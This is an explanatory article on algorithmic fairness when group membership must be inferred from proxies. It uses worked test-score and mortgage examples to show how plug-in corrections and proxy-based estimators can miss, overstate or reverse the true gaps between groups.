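All the remaining gap comes from one type of error, which affects the strongest members of the group the correction is meant to help. In lending, the same could happen to Black applicants in wealthy neighbourhoods whom BISG labels White.

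The table compares the versions of the correction. The added error is the increase in mean squared error over the uncorrected model, and the last column shows how far predictions drop as the score passes 0.5.

| Correction | Difference in averages | KS distance | W₂ distance | Added error | Drop at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.289 | 0 | None |
| True group known | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.021 | None within a group |
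| Hard, substituted | 0.094 | 0.25 | 0.108 | 0.025 | 0.375 |
| Soft, substituted | 0.125 | 0.3 | 0.132 | 0.013 | 0.25 |
| Hard, refitted | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.047 | 0.5 |

The hard substituted version adds more error than the full correction with known groups, yet it still leaves a gap between the group averages. With known groups, the employer could get the same gap by moving 62.5% of the way to parity, which would add only about 0.008 to the error, a third of what the hard substituted version adds. Part of this disadvantage is unavoidable when the group is unknown.

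### A better score can lead to a worse prediction

Under the hard correction, the prediction drops abruptly at a score of 0.5, from almost 0.625 to slightly more than 0.25. A candidate who scores 0.51 on the test gets a prediction of 0.265, less than half the 0.6175 that a candidate with a slightly lower score of 0.49 gets.

Above a score of 0.5, predictions stay below 0.625 until the score reaches 0.75. Everyone who scores between 0.5 and 0.75 therefore gets a lower prediction than a candidate who scored just under 0.5. These candidates make up a quarter of group +, half of group − and 37.5% of all candidates.

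The correction with known groups can also give a lower prediction to a candidate with a higher score, but only if the two belong to different groups. The employer could explain that each candidate's prediction reflects their rank within their own group. The plug-in, however, reverses the order of candidates within the same group. Two members of group + with scores of 0.49 and 0.51 get very different predictions because the classifier correctly assigned the first to group + but assigned the second to the other group.

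Hard corrections are prone to jumps in the prediction because the predicted group label switches abruptly, even when the probability behind it changes gradually. If the two groups' correction maps differ at the point where the label switches, a tiny change in someone's features causes a large change in their prediction.

### The soft correction

In the test-score example, the soft correction leaves a wider gap than the hard one, although it seems reasonable to expect the soft version to do better. The soft version does not treat a two-thirds probability as certainty, and averaging probabilities gave more accurate racial totals than assigning labels when researchers tested both on Florida voters.

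The two versions are identical below 0.5, where the classifier is certain. Above 0.5, the soft version gives everyone ⅓(0.75x + 0.25) + ⅔(1.5x − 0.5) = 1.25x − 0.25. This raises the average for the stronger half of group + from 0.625 under the hard version to 0.6875. Members of group − with the same scores get the same increase, because the employer can't tell the two groups apart, and the share of group − scoring above 0.5 is twice as large. The average for all of group + rises to 0.5625 and the average for group − rises to 0.6875, so the difference widens from 0.094 to 0.125. The KS distance between the groups is 0.3.

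The soft version adds less error than the hard one, 0.013 compared with 0.025, because it moves predictions above 0.5 only half as far. It is in effect a weaker correction, and an inefficient one, because with known groups the halfway correction would leave the same difference in averages while adding only 0.005 of error. Generali Lince and colleagues tested both versions on three public datasets, and the soft one left a larger Wasserstein gap on all three.

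The soft correction still drops suddenly from 0.625 to 0.375 at a score of 0.5, and candidates need a score of 0.7 to get back to a prediction of 0.625. The drop occurs because the probability that a candidate belongs to group + falls abruptly from 1 to one-third at that score. If this probability changed smoothly, the soft correction would too, though predictions could still fall gradually as scores rose.

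### Refitting the maps on the predicted groups

The refitted version starts from different groups, with the quarter of candidates who scored below 0.5 in predicted group + and the other three-quarters in predicted group −. The formula then weights these groups by 0.25 and 0.75, and the maps become x + 0.375 below 0.5 and x − 0.125 above it. The corrected predictions in both predicted groups are spread evenly between 0.375 and 0.875.

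In this example, the true groups also reach exact parity, because scores among candidates labelled − have the same distribution in both true groups. The mislabelled members of group + therefore receive the same distribution of predictions as the members of group −. In general, parity between predicted groups does not produce parity between true groups.

Parity here also adds 0.047 to the mean squared error, more than twice what it adds when the groups are known, and it makes the order reversal worse. The prediction drops from 0.875 to 0.375 as the score passes 0.5, so a candidate who scored 0.49 gets the same prediction as one who scored 0.99.

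In this example, refitting gives the most accurate predictor that satisfies parity without knowing the group, even though it reverses the order of some candidates. Divol and Gaucher proved more generally that the best such predictor need not preserve the order of the uncorrected predictions. Some reversals therefore result from requiring parity without knowing the group. The hard substituted plug-in is less defensible, because it reverses the order of many candidates and still does not achieve parity.

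### Yes-or-no decisions

Many employers and lenders only need to accept or reject people. If they know each person's group, they can do this fairly by using a different threshold for each group. Divol and Gaucher describe an earlier result for yes-or-no outcomes and known groups. The most accurate classifier that satisfies parity accepts everyone whose fully corrected prediction is above a fixed cut-off, which is the same as applying a separate threshold to each group's original scores.

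Suppose the employer in the example accepts candidates with a corrected prediction of at least 0.625. This requires a score of at least 0.5 from group + and 0.75 from group −, so half of each group is accepted. With the hard substituted plug-in, nobody benefits from the lower threshold, because the classifier gives the label + only to candidates who scored below 0.5. Everyone else needs 0.75. The employer therefore accepts 25% of group + and 50% of group −, as it would if it made no correction and required a score of 0.75 from everyone.

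A lower cut-off makes the plug-in look better at closing the gap between groups but worse at treating candidates consistently by score. At 0.4, the thresholds are 0.2 for group + and 0.6 for group −, and with known groups the employer would accept 80% of each. The plug-in accepts 70% of group + and 80% of group −. An uncorrected threshold that accepted as many candidates overall would accept 50% and 100%, so the plug-in closes most of the gap. But it accepts candidates who scored between 0.2 and 0.5, rejects those who scored between 0.5 and 0.6, and accepts everyone above 0.6. A candidate rejected with a score of 0.55 could fairly object that someone with 0.25 was accepted.

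### How common the procedure is

Generali Lince and colleagues call it "a common heuristic" to predict the group with a probabilistic classifier and then apply the map for known groups. They cite three works in support, but none is a clear example of the procedure.

The closest work is *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information* (Awasthi, Kleindessner and Morgenstern, 2019), which corrects a model using guessed groups. It concerns yes-or-no predictions and equalised odds, so it uses no transport maps. Its method changes some of a classifier's answers at random, with probabilities that depend on the original answer and the person's group. Awasthi and colleagues use guessed groups to choose these probabilities but true groups to apply them. In one experiment, they guessed the gender of people in a survey of drug use from two personality scores. The guesses were wrong 40%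 of the time, but they applied the correction using the recorded gender. The substituted plug-in does the reverse, because the developer knows the true groups while fitting the correction but has to guess them when applying it. Awasthi and colleagues left the case of wrong groups at prediction time to future work.

The second work, by Chen and colleagues, uses predicted race to measure differences in loan approvals but does not correct any decisions. The third, *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* by Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), is also about assessing fairness, and Generali Lince and colleagues credit it with impossibility results.

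*Proxy Fairness*, a 2018 study by Gupta and colleagues, is closer to the refitted version. Awasthi and colleagues report that it found that improving a fairness measure for proxy groups can also improve it for the true groups. This supports the idea that developers use proxies to try to make models fair, but it does not show how many use correction maps. The legal limits on using predicted race in individual lending decisions are also a reason to doubt that the full procedure is widespread among American lenders.

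## Why parity between predicted groups is not parity between real groups

In the test-score example, refitting the correction maps on the predicted groups also produced exact parity between the true groups, but only because of how the scores were distributed. Generali Lince and colleagues proved that neither the refitted nor the substituted plug-in guarantees parity between the true groups. They call the result folklore and include a proof because they could not find one to cite.

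Ŝ(X) is again the most probable group, and ⊥ means "is statistically independent of". Their proposition has two parts:

- f(X) ⊥ Ŝ(X) does not imply f(X) ⊥ S. Predictions can have the same distribution in both predicted groups but different distributions in the true groups. This is how the refitted plug-in can fail.
- f(X, S) ⊥ S does not imply f(X, Ŝ(X)) ⊥ S. A correction that achieves parity when it uses the true group can lose it when it uses the predicted group. This is how the substituted plug-in can fail.

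One counterexample is enough to prove each part. The test-score example works for the substituted plug-in, which left a KS distance of 0.25 there. The refitted plug-in needs a different example.

### A correction that overshoots

Suppose again that a test score between 0 and 1 predicts performance perfectly and that the two groups are the same size. This time, the scores are distributed as follows and are spread evenly within each range.

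| Score | Share of group + | Share of group − | Most probable group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 80% | 0% | + |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 0% | 60% | − |
| 0.75 to 1 | 20% | 40% | − |

Above 0.75, candidates from group − are twice as common as candidates from group +, so the best guess is group −. The classifier is right about everyone in group − and 80% of group +, or 90% of all candidates, compared with 75% in the earlier example.

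The classifier labels 40% of candidates +, and their scores are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5. The other 60% have scores spread evenly between 0.5 and 1. The two distributions have the same shape and are 0.5 apart, so the refitted correction simply shifts them together:

f(x) = x + 0.3 if x ≤ 0.5, and f(x) = x − 0.2 if x > 0.5.

Predictions in both predicted groups are now spread evenly between 0.3 and 0.8, which is exact parity. But an employer that accepted everyone above 0.55 would accept 60% of group + and only 40% of group −.

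| Gap between the true groups | Uncorrected | Refitted correction |
|---|---|---|
| Average of group + minus average of group − | −0.35 | +0.05 |
| KS distance | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| W₂ distance | 0.381 | 0.057 |

The correction removes most of the gap but overshoots. Before the correction, group + averages 0.375 and group − averages 0.725. Afterwards, they average 0.575 and 0.525, so group + now has the higher average.

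### What remains when the predicted groups match

The remaining gap comes from the people the classifier labelled −, who include all of group − and the top fifth of group +. The candidates from group + all scored above 0.75, while most of those from group − scored below it. The correction lowers all their scores by 0.2, so the difference between the two groups stays the same. Afterwards, the candidates from group + average 0.675 and those from group − average 0.525.

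The same reasoning works for any classifier and any predictor. For a threshold t, let F₊,ₖ(t) be the share of people with a prediction of at most t among those who belong to group + and whose predicted group is k. Define F₋,ₖ(t) in the same way for group −, and let Dₖ = F₊,ₖ − F₋,ₖ be the difference between the true groups within predicted group k. If a share qₖ of predicted group k really belongs to group +, the distribution in the whole predicted group is

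Gₖ = qₖF₊,ₖ + (1 − qₖ)F₋,ₖ.

It follows that F₊,ₖ = Gₖ + (1 − qₖ)Dₖ and F₋,ₖ = Gₖ − qₖDₖ. Each true group's distribution is a weighted average of its distributions in the two predicted groups. Subtracting one true group's average from the other's gives

true gap = (a − b) × proxy gap + w₊D₊ + w₋D₋.

The proxy gap, G₊ − G₋, is the difference between the predicted groups. The classifier labels a share a of group + and a share b of group − as +. The weights are wₖ = P(Ŝ = k) × qₖ(1 − qₖ)/(p₊p₋), so a predicted group that contains members of only one true group has zero weight. The formula also holds for differences in averages.

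In the example, a − b is 0.8. The weight w₊ is zero because everyone labelled + belongs to group +, and w₋ is 0.6 × (1/6 × 5/6)/0.25 = 1/3. Before the correction, the difference in averages is therefore

0.8 × (0.25 − 0.75) + 1/3 × (0.875 − 0.725) = −0.4 + 0.05 = −0.35.

Refitting removes the −0.4 part of the gap and leaves the +0.05 part, so the gap changes from negative to positive.

Parity between predicted groups makes the proxy gap zero but has no effect on the other terms, which measure how much predictions still depend on the true group within each predicted group. In lending, these terms would include any difference in scores between White applicants and the Black applicants whom BISG labels White. If those Black applicants have lower scores, refitting leaves them at a disadvantage within that predicted group, and if they have higher scores, refitting can overcorrect.

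### When the true groups look alike within each predicted group

Parity between predicted groups implies parity between true groups if predictions are independent of the true group given the predicted group (f(X) ⊥ S | Ŝ). Both D terms are then zero, and the true gap is (a − b) times the proxy gap.

The earlier test-score example met this condition because the true groups had the same distribution of scores among people labelled −. With a = 0.5 and b = 0, the uncorrected difference in averages was 0.5 × (0.25 − 0.75) = −0.25, all of it from the proxy gap. Refitting closed the proxy gap and therefore the true gap.

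The two examples differ in how much information the label loses. In the earlier one, everyone labelled − had the same one-third probability of belonging to group +, so the label kept all the information about the group that the score contained. In the example where the correction overshoots, that probability is zero for candidates labelled − who scored below 0.75 and one-third for those who scored above it. They all have the same label, but their predictions still differ.

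The condition holds for every predictor based on the features if everyone in a predicted group has the same probability of belonging to each real group. Real classifiers rarely come close to this. For example, the Williams applicant, with a 44.5% probability of being Black, gets the same label as someone with a 1% probability.

McCartan and colleagues discuss a similar condition for estimating racial disparities: the outcome is independent of race given a person's surname, address and other recorded characteristics. They consider it appropriate for checking an algorithm's decisions if the race probabilities use all the information that the algorithm uses. The algorithm gives two people with identical information the same decision, whatever their race. This argument fails when a single label replaces the full set of features.

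### When the labelling errors are random

Parity also carries over if predictions are independent of the predicted group once the true group is known, or f(X) ⊥ Ŝ | S. This means that the people a classifier mislabels have the same distribution of predictions as the other members of their true group. Each predicted group is then a simple mixture of the two true groups, in proportions q₊ to 1 − q₊ for predicted group + and q₋ to 1 − q₋ for predicted group −. Subtracting one mixture from the other gives

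proxy gap = true gap × [P(S = + | Ŝ = +) − P(S = + | Ŝ = −)].

In *Noise-tolerant fair classification*, Lamy, Zhong and colleagues (2019) proved a version of this result for average differences between groups. The factor in brackets is zero only if the labels contain no information about the true group. Otherwise, the proxy gap is zero exactly when the true gap is zero.

Purely random errors meet the condition. They can arise by design, when people report their group through a procedure that protects their privacy by sometimes replacing the true answer with a random one. For yes-or-no predictions and any number of groups, Mozannar, Ohannessian and Srebro (2020) proved in *Fair Learning with Private Demographic Data* that, under this procedure, a predictor that uses only the features satisfies parity between the reported groups if and only if it satisfies parity between the true groups.

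A developer who accepts a small gap between the true groups has to multiply that limit by the factor in brackets to get the limit for the proxy gap. If the groups are the same size and 15% of labels are wrong at random, the factor is 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.7. To keep the true gap below 10 percentage points, the developer has to keep the proxy gap below 7. Lamy and colleagues tested this on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether people convicted of crimes will reoffend, after randomly changing 15% of the race labels. When they trained a model with the original limit on the proxy gap, the true gap greatly exceeded that limit. Tightening the limit by the right factor brought the true gap roughly to the target, with a small loss of accuracy.

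These results do not apply to the plug-in correction, which uses the predicted label to make each prediction. Mozannar and colleagues warn that such methods can discriminate between true groups even when they satisfy a fairness criterion for the reported ones. For example, suppose two groups of equal size have average scores of 70 and 50, and 20% of the labels in each group are wrong at random. The predicted groups then average 66 and 54. The developer closes this gap by subtracting 6 points from everyone labelled as belonging to the higher-scoring group and adding 6 to everyone else.

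| | Higher-scoring group | Lower-scoring group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted groups, before | 66 | 54 | 12 |
| Predicted groups, after | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| True groups, before | 70 | 50 | 20 |
| True groups, after | 66.4 | 53.6 | 12.8 |

Almost two-thirds of the true gap remains, even though the labelling errors were unrelated to anyone's score. Before the correction, mislabelled people had the same average score as the rest of their true group. After it, the two averages differ by 12 points, so the condition no longer holds. A model trained to satisfy parity between the noisy groups without using the group label as an input would not have this problem.

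### Why both conditions usually fail

In a typical plug-in correction, the group classifier and the prediction model use the same or closely related features. The classifier then mislabels people whose features resemble the other group's, and those features also affect their predictions. In the example where the correction overshoots, the mislabelled members of group + have an average score of 0.875, while the rest of the group averages 0.25. Predictions therefore depend on the predicted group even among people in the same true group.

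Among people with the same predicted group, predictions also depend on the true group, because the group label summarizes the features much more crudely than the prediction does. Adding features can make the group classifier more accurate without solving this problem. As long as some people's features leave their group uncertain, the classifier will mislabel some of them, and the predictions for them may differ from those for others with the same label.

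A proxy based on other data, such as names, may have errors that are closer to random. McCartan and colleagues assume that surname is independent of the outcome among people of the same race who live in the same place and share other recorded characteristics. In their example about party registration, this means that White voters named Smith are as likely to favour a given party as White voters named Thomas in the same area, which they find plausible. It is much less plausible that White and Black voters named Smith in the same area have the same party preferences, as they would if party preference were independent of race given surname and address.

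Even the surname assumption can fail if an employer discriminates against certain names, or if a surname indicates national origin within a broad category such as Asian. The assumption also applies only to comparisons between people who live in the same place, so it does not rule out the errors that BISG makes for Black applicants in wealthy neighbourhoods. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* likewise attributes correlations among errors in predicted race to geography and socioeconomic differences.

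Generali Lince and colleagues think the assumptions behind proxy-based guarantees are often too strong in practice. More recent methods have the same weakness. *Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (2026) proposes a method that infers hidden groups from patterns in the data and limits how much predictions depend on them. It warns that the true groups may get less protection if the inferred groups overlap too much or the statistical model is wrong.

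### The case for using proxies anyway

A correction that does not guarantee parity may still reduce unfairness. Gupta, Cotter and colleagues (2018) took this view in *Proxy Fairness* and tested whether making yes-or-no classifiers fairer to proxy groups also made them fairer to the groups of interest. For each proxy group, their method added a constant to every member's score, choosing the constants that gave the best fairness on the training data.

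In most of the experiments, the researchers aimed for what they call accurate coverage, where the share of positive predictions in each group matches the group's actual share of positive outcomes. The table shows the average error in percentage points across the true groups, measured on new data. The comparisons of gender and race use Adult, a US census dataset for predicting who earns more than $50,000 a year. The others use data from an internet company.

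| True groups | Proxy groups | Uncorrected | Corrected with proxy groups | Corrected with true groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, medium and large businesses | Number of photos | 9.3 | 6.6 | 0.3 |
| 500 content providers | 100 categories by size | 16.1 | 13.9 | 6.3 |
| Gender | Race | 2.8 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Race | Gender | 3.7 | 2.2 | 2.1 |
| 16 world regions | Chain business or not | 4.5 | 4.1 | 2.6 |
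| 24 languages | 35 countries | 24.0 | 25.3 | 25.3 |

Correcting with proxies reduced the error in five of the six comparisons, though usually by much less than correcting with the true groups did. In the other comparison, some groups had so few examples that even correcting with the true languages increased the error. When the researchers corrected only the ten largest countries, the error across languages fell slightly, to 23.8.

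Gupta and colleagues were surprised that gender worked so well as a proxy for race, since the two are only weakly related. Their fairness measure may partly explain this. If a classifier makes too few positive predictions in every group, correcting the total for men and for women also raises the total for each race. Demographic parity compares groups with each other, so fixing a shortfall shared by all groups would not improve it. When the researchers instead tried to equalise true positive rates, using gender as a proxy reduced the error across races only from 8.7 to 8.5 points.

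They also proved a lemma about when proxies should help. It concerns two sets of model parameter settings: those that satisfy the fairness requirement for the true groups and those that satisfy it for the proxy groups. The lemma assumes that each set is convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points, that the two sets overlap, and that accuracy falls equally in every direction from the most accurate model. Under these assumptions, the best model that satisfies the proxy requirement is no farther from the overlap than the uncorrected model was.

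This does not guarantee that the new model is fairer to the true groups. Gupta and colleagues show that the new model can satisfy both requirements, but it can also move closer to the overlap and still become less fair. If the uncorrected model was already fair, the proxy requirement only reduces accuracy. If the regions do not overlap, both fairness and accuracy can get worse. For demographic parity, the regions overlap whenever the model can give everyone the same prediction, because identical predictions satisfy parity for any groups, so overlap alone is weak evidence that a proxy will help.

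The results depend heavily on the choice of proxy. Gupta and colleagues expected better results from proxies closely related to the true groups, and from less flexible models. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025), a survey of fairness methods for incomplete demographic data, warns that developers often choose proxies in advance and that these may not suit the dataset.

*Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2020) states that fairness between noisy groups does not guarantee fairness between the true ones. But it also proves that if the predicted groups satisfy parity, the share of a true group that gets a yes decision differs from the overall share by at most the total variation distance between that true group and the corresponding predicted group. This distance measures how much the two groups' distributions of features and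 outcomes differ.

In the example where the correction overshoots, the distances are 0.2 for group + and 0.1 for group −. The theorem therefore limits the gap in acceptance rates to 30 percentage points, and the largest actual gap is 20. If a predicted group is the same size as the true one, the distance is no greater than the share of the true group that the classifier mislabels. A classifier that mislabels 10% of each group would then leave a gap of at most 20 points. But if it mislabelled 45% of each group, close to BIFSG's error rate for Asian women, the limit would be 90 points, which is almost no protection.

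## Why the same proxy misreports the gap that remains

A lender or employer that has corrected its predictions needs to know whether a gap remains between the true groups. If it has no record of those groups and used the refitted plug-in, comparing the predicted groups won't reveal the gap. Refitting gives the predicted groups the same distribution of predictions, so the comparison shows no gap, however large the gap between the true groups is.

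In the example where the correction overshoots, an employer that accepts everyone above 0.55 accepts 50% of each predicted group, so comparing the predicted groups shows no gap even though the true groups' acceptance rates differ by 20 points. The same comparison can also overstate a gap. In the first test-score example, the hard substituted plug-in left a difference of 0.094 between the true groups' averages, but the predicted groups' averages differ by 0.625 − 0.4375 = 0.1875, twice as much.

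The same thing happens when developers train a model to be fair to predicted groups. In *Weak Proxies are Sufficient and Preferable for Fairness with Missing Sensitive Attributes*, Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2022) trained a model to detect smiles in CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs. They required it to find smiles as often in people a noisy classifier labelled male as in those it labelled female. On new photographs, the rates for actual men and women still differed by 5.8 percentage points, compared with 2.1 points after training with the recorded gender.

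### Two ways to estimate the gap

Chen and colleagues analysed two estimators of the gap in approval rates. The thresholded estimator labels a person as a member of a group if the group probability exceeds a threshold q of at least 0.5. It drops everyone whose probabilities are all too low, then compares approval rates between the labelled groups. The weighted estimator assigns no labels. It counts each person partly in every group, so someone with a 70% probability of belonging to race A counts as 0.7 of a person in race A and 0.3 in race B. The estimated approval rate of group u is

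Σ P(S = u | Zᵢ) Ŷᵢ / Σ P(S = u | Zᵢ),

where Ŷᵢ is 1 if the lender approves person i and 0 if it does not, and Zᵢ is the information that the group classifier uses, such as a surname and address.

In Chen and colleagues' example of two neighbourhoods, 70 of the 100 high-income applicants and 30 of the 100 low-income applicants belong to race A. The group classifier predicts race from the neighbourhood alone. With a threshold of 0.5, it labels all 100 high-income applicants A and all 100 low-income applicants B.

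When the lender approves only applicants from the high-income neighbourhood, the true gap is 40 points. The thresholded estimate is 100 points, because every applicant labelled A gets a loan and no applicant labelled B does.

Their second policy favours race B within each neighbourhood, though high-income applicants still do better:

| Neighbourhood | Approval rate, race A | Approval rate, race B | Approval rate, everyone |
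|---|---|---|---|
| High income | 70% | 80% | 73% |
| Low income | 20% | 30% | 27% |

Overall, the lender approves 55% of race A and 45% of race B, a gap of 10 points. The thresholded estimate of this gap is 73 − 27 = 46 points. The weighted estimate of the approval rate is 0.7 × 73 + 0.3 × 27 = 59.2% for race A and 40.8% for race B, a gap of 18.4 points.

The table below adds a third policy, which swaps the two races' approval rates within each neighbourhood. All gaps are in percentage points.

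| Policy | True gap | Thresholded estimate | Weighted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbourhood alone decides | 40 | 100 | 40 |
| Race B favoured by 10 points in each neighbourhood | 10 | 46 | 18.4 |
| Race A favoured by 10 points in each neighbourhood | 30 | 54 | 21.6 |

The thresholded estimate is much too large in all three cases. The weighted estimate is exact in the first, too large in the second and too small in the third.

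### What determines the error

Chen and colleagues proved a formula for the error of each estimator in large samples. For the thresholded estimator, let w be the share of people labelled as group u who really belong to the other group. Let m be the share of group u that the label misses, including anyone dropped. Their formula then simplifies to

error in group u's approval rate = wΔ₁ − mΔ₂.

Δ₁ is the approval rate of people wrongly labelled u minus that of people correctly labelled u. Δ₂ is the approval rate of members of u whom the proxy missed minus that of people correctly labelled u.

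Under the second lending policy, w and m are both 0.3. For race A, the approval rate is 80% for wrongly labelled applicants, 70% for correctly labelled ones and 20% for missed ones. The estimate for race A is therefore 0.3 × 10 + 0.3 × 50 = 18 points too high. Race B's is 18 points too low for the same reasons, so the estimated gap is 36 points too large. Chen and colleagues use this policy to illustrate the effect of treating neighbours of different races differently, but that effect accounts for only 6 of the 36 points. The other 30 come from each race's missed applicants, because they live in the other neighbourhood and have very different approval rates from the correctly labelled ones.

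The weighted estimator has a single source of error, which is any difference in approval between people of different groups who look the same to the classifier. Write p(Z) for the probability of belonging to race A and d(Z) for race A's approval rate minus race B's among people with the same Z. With two groups, the result of Chen and colleagues becomes

weighted estimate − true gap = −E[p(Z)(1 − p(Z)) d(Z)] / (P(S = A) P(S = B)).

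Under the second policy, d is −10 points in both neighbourhoods and p(1 − p) is 0.21, so the estimate is 0.21 × 10/0.25 = 8.4 points too high. If the lender favours race A among neighbours, the weighted estimator understates the gap, and the error is largest where the classifier is least certain.

Proxies based on names alone have similar problems. Chasalow and colleagues derived the error in a gap estimated from name-based labels and found that the error depends on how outcomes differ between people of the same race whose names put them in different predicted groups.

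### The test on mortgage data

Mortgage records include each applicant's race, so Chen and colleagues could compare the estimates with the truth. They used about 17 million American applications from 2011 and 2012. The public records omit surnames, so they used the racial make-up of the applicant's census tract as the proxy.

The thresholded estimator exaggerated the gaps between White applicants and both Black and Hispanic applicants because it estimated the White approval rate about correctly but underestimated the Black and Hispanic rates. The Black and Hispanic applicants it labelled correctly lived in tracts where their group was a large majority, and these tracts tended to have lower incomes and approval rates. Chen and colleagues think this largely explains why earlier studies found that BISG exaggerated racial gaps.

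As the threshold rose from 0.5 to 0.9, the share of applicants the estimator dropped grew from 6.5% to 63%, and the exaggeration of the gap grew too. The error was smaller at 0.5 because two errors in opposite directions partly cancelled out. That might not happen in other data, so a low threshold is not a safe choice either. An analyst without true race data cannot find the best threshold.

The weighted estimator instead understated both gaps. Most people lived in tracts where White applicants had a higher approval rate than their Black or Hispanic neighbours, as in the third lending policy. For Asian applicants, the thresholded estimate could be too high or too low, depending on the threshold, and the weighted estimate was slightly too low.

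### When weighting is exact

The weighted estimate is exact if the outcome is independent of the group given the information that the classifier uses, because d(Z) is then zero everywhere. This independence is a strong assumption for a loan officer's decisions, but McCartan and colleagues argue that it is reasonable for an algorithm's decisions if the group classifier uses everything that the algorithm uses.

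The employer in the overshooting example could therefore have found the gap that it missed by using predicted groups. With 100 candidates in each group and a cut-off of 0.55, the employer accepts 40 candidates with test scores between 0.25 and 0.5, who certainly belong to group +, and 60 with scores above 0.75, who each have a one-third probability of belonging to it. Weighting each candidate by these probabilities gives 40 + 60/3 = 60 accepted candidates in group + and 60 × 2/3 = 40 in group −, which are the true numbers. Repeating the calculation at every cut-off gives each group's whole distribution of predictions, from which the employer can compute the KS distance.

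This works only if the probabilities are correct for the people the employer is checking. They must also be based on the right inputs, so BISG probabilities would not work for a credit model based on income and debts. If staff sometimes override the model, the result describes the model's predictions but may not describe the final decisions.

The guarantee covers demographic parity but not equalised odds. People with identical features get identical predictions, but some repay and others default. If repayment still depends on the group among such people, the weighted estimates of true and false positive rates can be wrong.

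### The range of gaps that fit the data

Without such an assumption, more data of the same kind does not help. In *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, Kallus, Mao and Zhou consider an analyst with two datasets, one containing decisions and proxies, such as addresses, and the other containing proxies and race. No dataset links decisions to race. They proved that the analyst cannot calculate the gap in approval rates from the two datasets, however large they are, if the proxies leave both the race and the decision uncertain for some of the same people.

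One can calculate the smallest and largest gaps that fit the data. Suppose a share p of a neighbourhood's applicants belong to race A and the lender approves a share r of all applicants there. The share of applicants there who both belong to race A and are approved must lie between max(0, p + r − 1) and min(p, r).

Under the second lending policy, the lender approves 73 people in the high-income neighbourhood and 27 in the other. If as many of these loans as possible went to race A, 97 of its 100 members would have one, compared with 3 of race B's 100. If as many as possible went to race B, it would have 57 loans and race A would have 43. The true gap could therefore be anything from −14 to +94 points. Under the first policy, the neighbourhood fully determines the decision, so the only possible gap is 40 points.

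Kallus, Mao and Zhou calculated such ranges for 14,903 mortgage applications from White, Black and Asian or Pacific Islander applicants with incomes of up to $100,000, using county, income, or both as proxies. Every range contained the true gap, but all were wide and included zero. When they also assumed that race and approval are related in similar ways at similar incomes, the income data suggested that White applicants were approved about as often as Black applicants or more often. The size of the difference remained very uncertain.

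Better proxies can make the ranges useful. The same researchers studied a formula for recommending doses of warfarin, a blood thinner, to 4,891 patients. Genetic markers predicted both race and the right dose well. Using these markers as proxies, the researchers could establish that among patients who needed a high dose, the formula recommended one less often to Asian patients than to others.

Rankings have the same problem. Ghazimatin, Kleindessner and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Fairness of Rankings under Noisy Sensitive Information*, give the example of a recruiting tool that ranks two men, Bob and Charles, first and second, and two women, Alicia and Clair, third and fourth. If a classifier mistakes Charles for a woman and Clair for a man, the people it labels female are second and third, and the ranking looks balanced.

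They also proved that an analyst who has only scores and predicted groups cannot distinguish a perfectly fair ranking from a maximally unfair one. Suppose scores are spread evenly between 0 and 2, and a classifier puts everyone above 1 in the first group and everyone else in the second. If the predicted groups are all correct, every member of the first group outranks every member of the second. If a coin toss determines true membership instead, the ranking is fair, but the analyst sees the same data.

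### Regression on the group probability

Some recent methods replace the assumption behind the weighted estimator with a different one. Fisher, Lesnik and Schäfer (2025), in *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race*, assume that the proxy is unrelated to approval among people of the same race. This resembles the assumption about surnames that McCartan and colleagues make. The approval rate among people with a probability p of belonging to race A is then

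p × (race A's approval rate) + (1 − p) × (race B's approval rate).

This is a straight line in p whose slope is the true gap, so an analyst can estimate the gap with an ordinary regression of approvals on group probabilities.

For example, suppose the lender approves 70% of race A applicants and 50% of race B applicants in both neighbourhoods. It then approves 64% overall in the high-income neighbourhood, where p is 0.7, and 56% in the low-income one, where p is 0.3. The slope is 8/0.4 = 20 points, which is the true gap. The thresholded estimate is 8 points and the weighted estimate is 3.2.

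If the neighbourhood itself affects approval, however, regression does far worse than weighting. Under the first lending policy, its estimate of the 40-point gap would be 100/0.4 = 250 points. An analyst would notice that this is impossible, but a smaller error of the same kind would look plausible. Fisher and colleagues therefore also offer a version that uses surnames without addresses, though its estimates are less precise.

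Fisher and colleagues, who work partly at the company Stratyfy, tested their method on 2023 mortgage data from Los Angeles, some of it simulated. When they estimated the Black approval rate as a percentage of the White rate, the typical error was 10.6 percentage points with the weighted estimator and standard race probabilities, and 2.2 points with their method. Their method also adjusted the race probabilities for income, so the improvement does not come from the regression alone.

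A 2023 analysis of small-business loan applications by Greenwald and colleagues suggests that weighting understates gaps in practice. The racial gap in approval rates was 1.4 percentage points when weighted by BISG probabilities and 2.3 points with image-based probabilities.

All these estimates can be wrong if the probabilities are inaccurate. *Identification of Latent Group Effects under Conditional Calibration* (2026) derives the largest error that miscalibration could cause in a regression estimate, given a limit on how far off any probability is. An analyst could use such a bound to check whether a measured gap would remain after allowing for errors like those the CFPB found in BISG's probabilities for mortgage applicants.

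### A more accurate classifier can give a worse estimate

Awasthi, Beutel and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Fairness of Machine Learning Models Under Uncertain and Incomplete Information*, found that the most accurate group classifier is not reliably the best choice. They trained several classifiers to guess gender in the Adult census dataset, then used the guesses to check a model that predicts high incomes. The model's true positive rates for men and women actually differed by 11.5 percentage points.

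| Gender classifier | Accuracy | Estimated gap in true positive rates |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 84.5% | 12.4 points |
| Logistic regression, all features | 84.3% | 14.5 points |
| Support vector machine | 83.8% | 20.5 points |
| Neural network | 83.4% | 10.3 points |
| Logistic regression, three features | 82.7% | 12.0 points |

The least accurate classifier gave the best estimate. The support vector machine was more accurate, but its estimate was almost twice the true gap.

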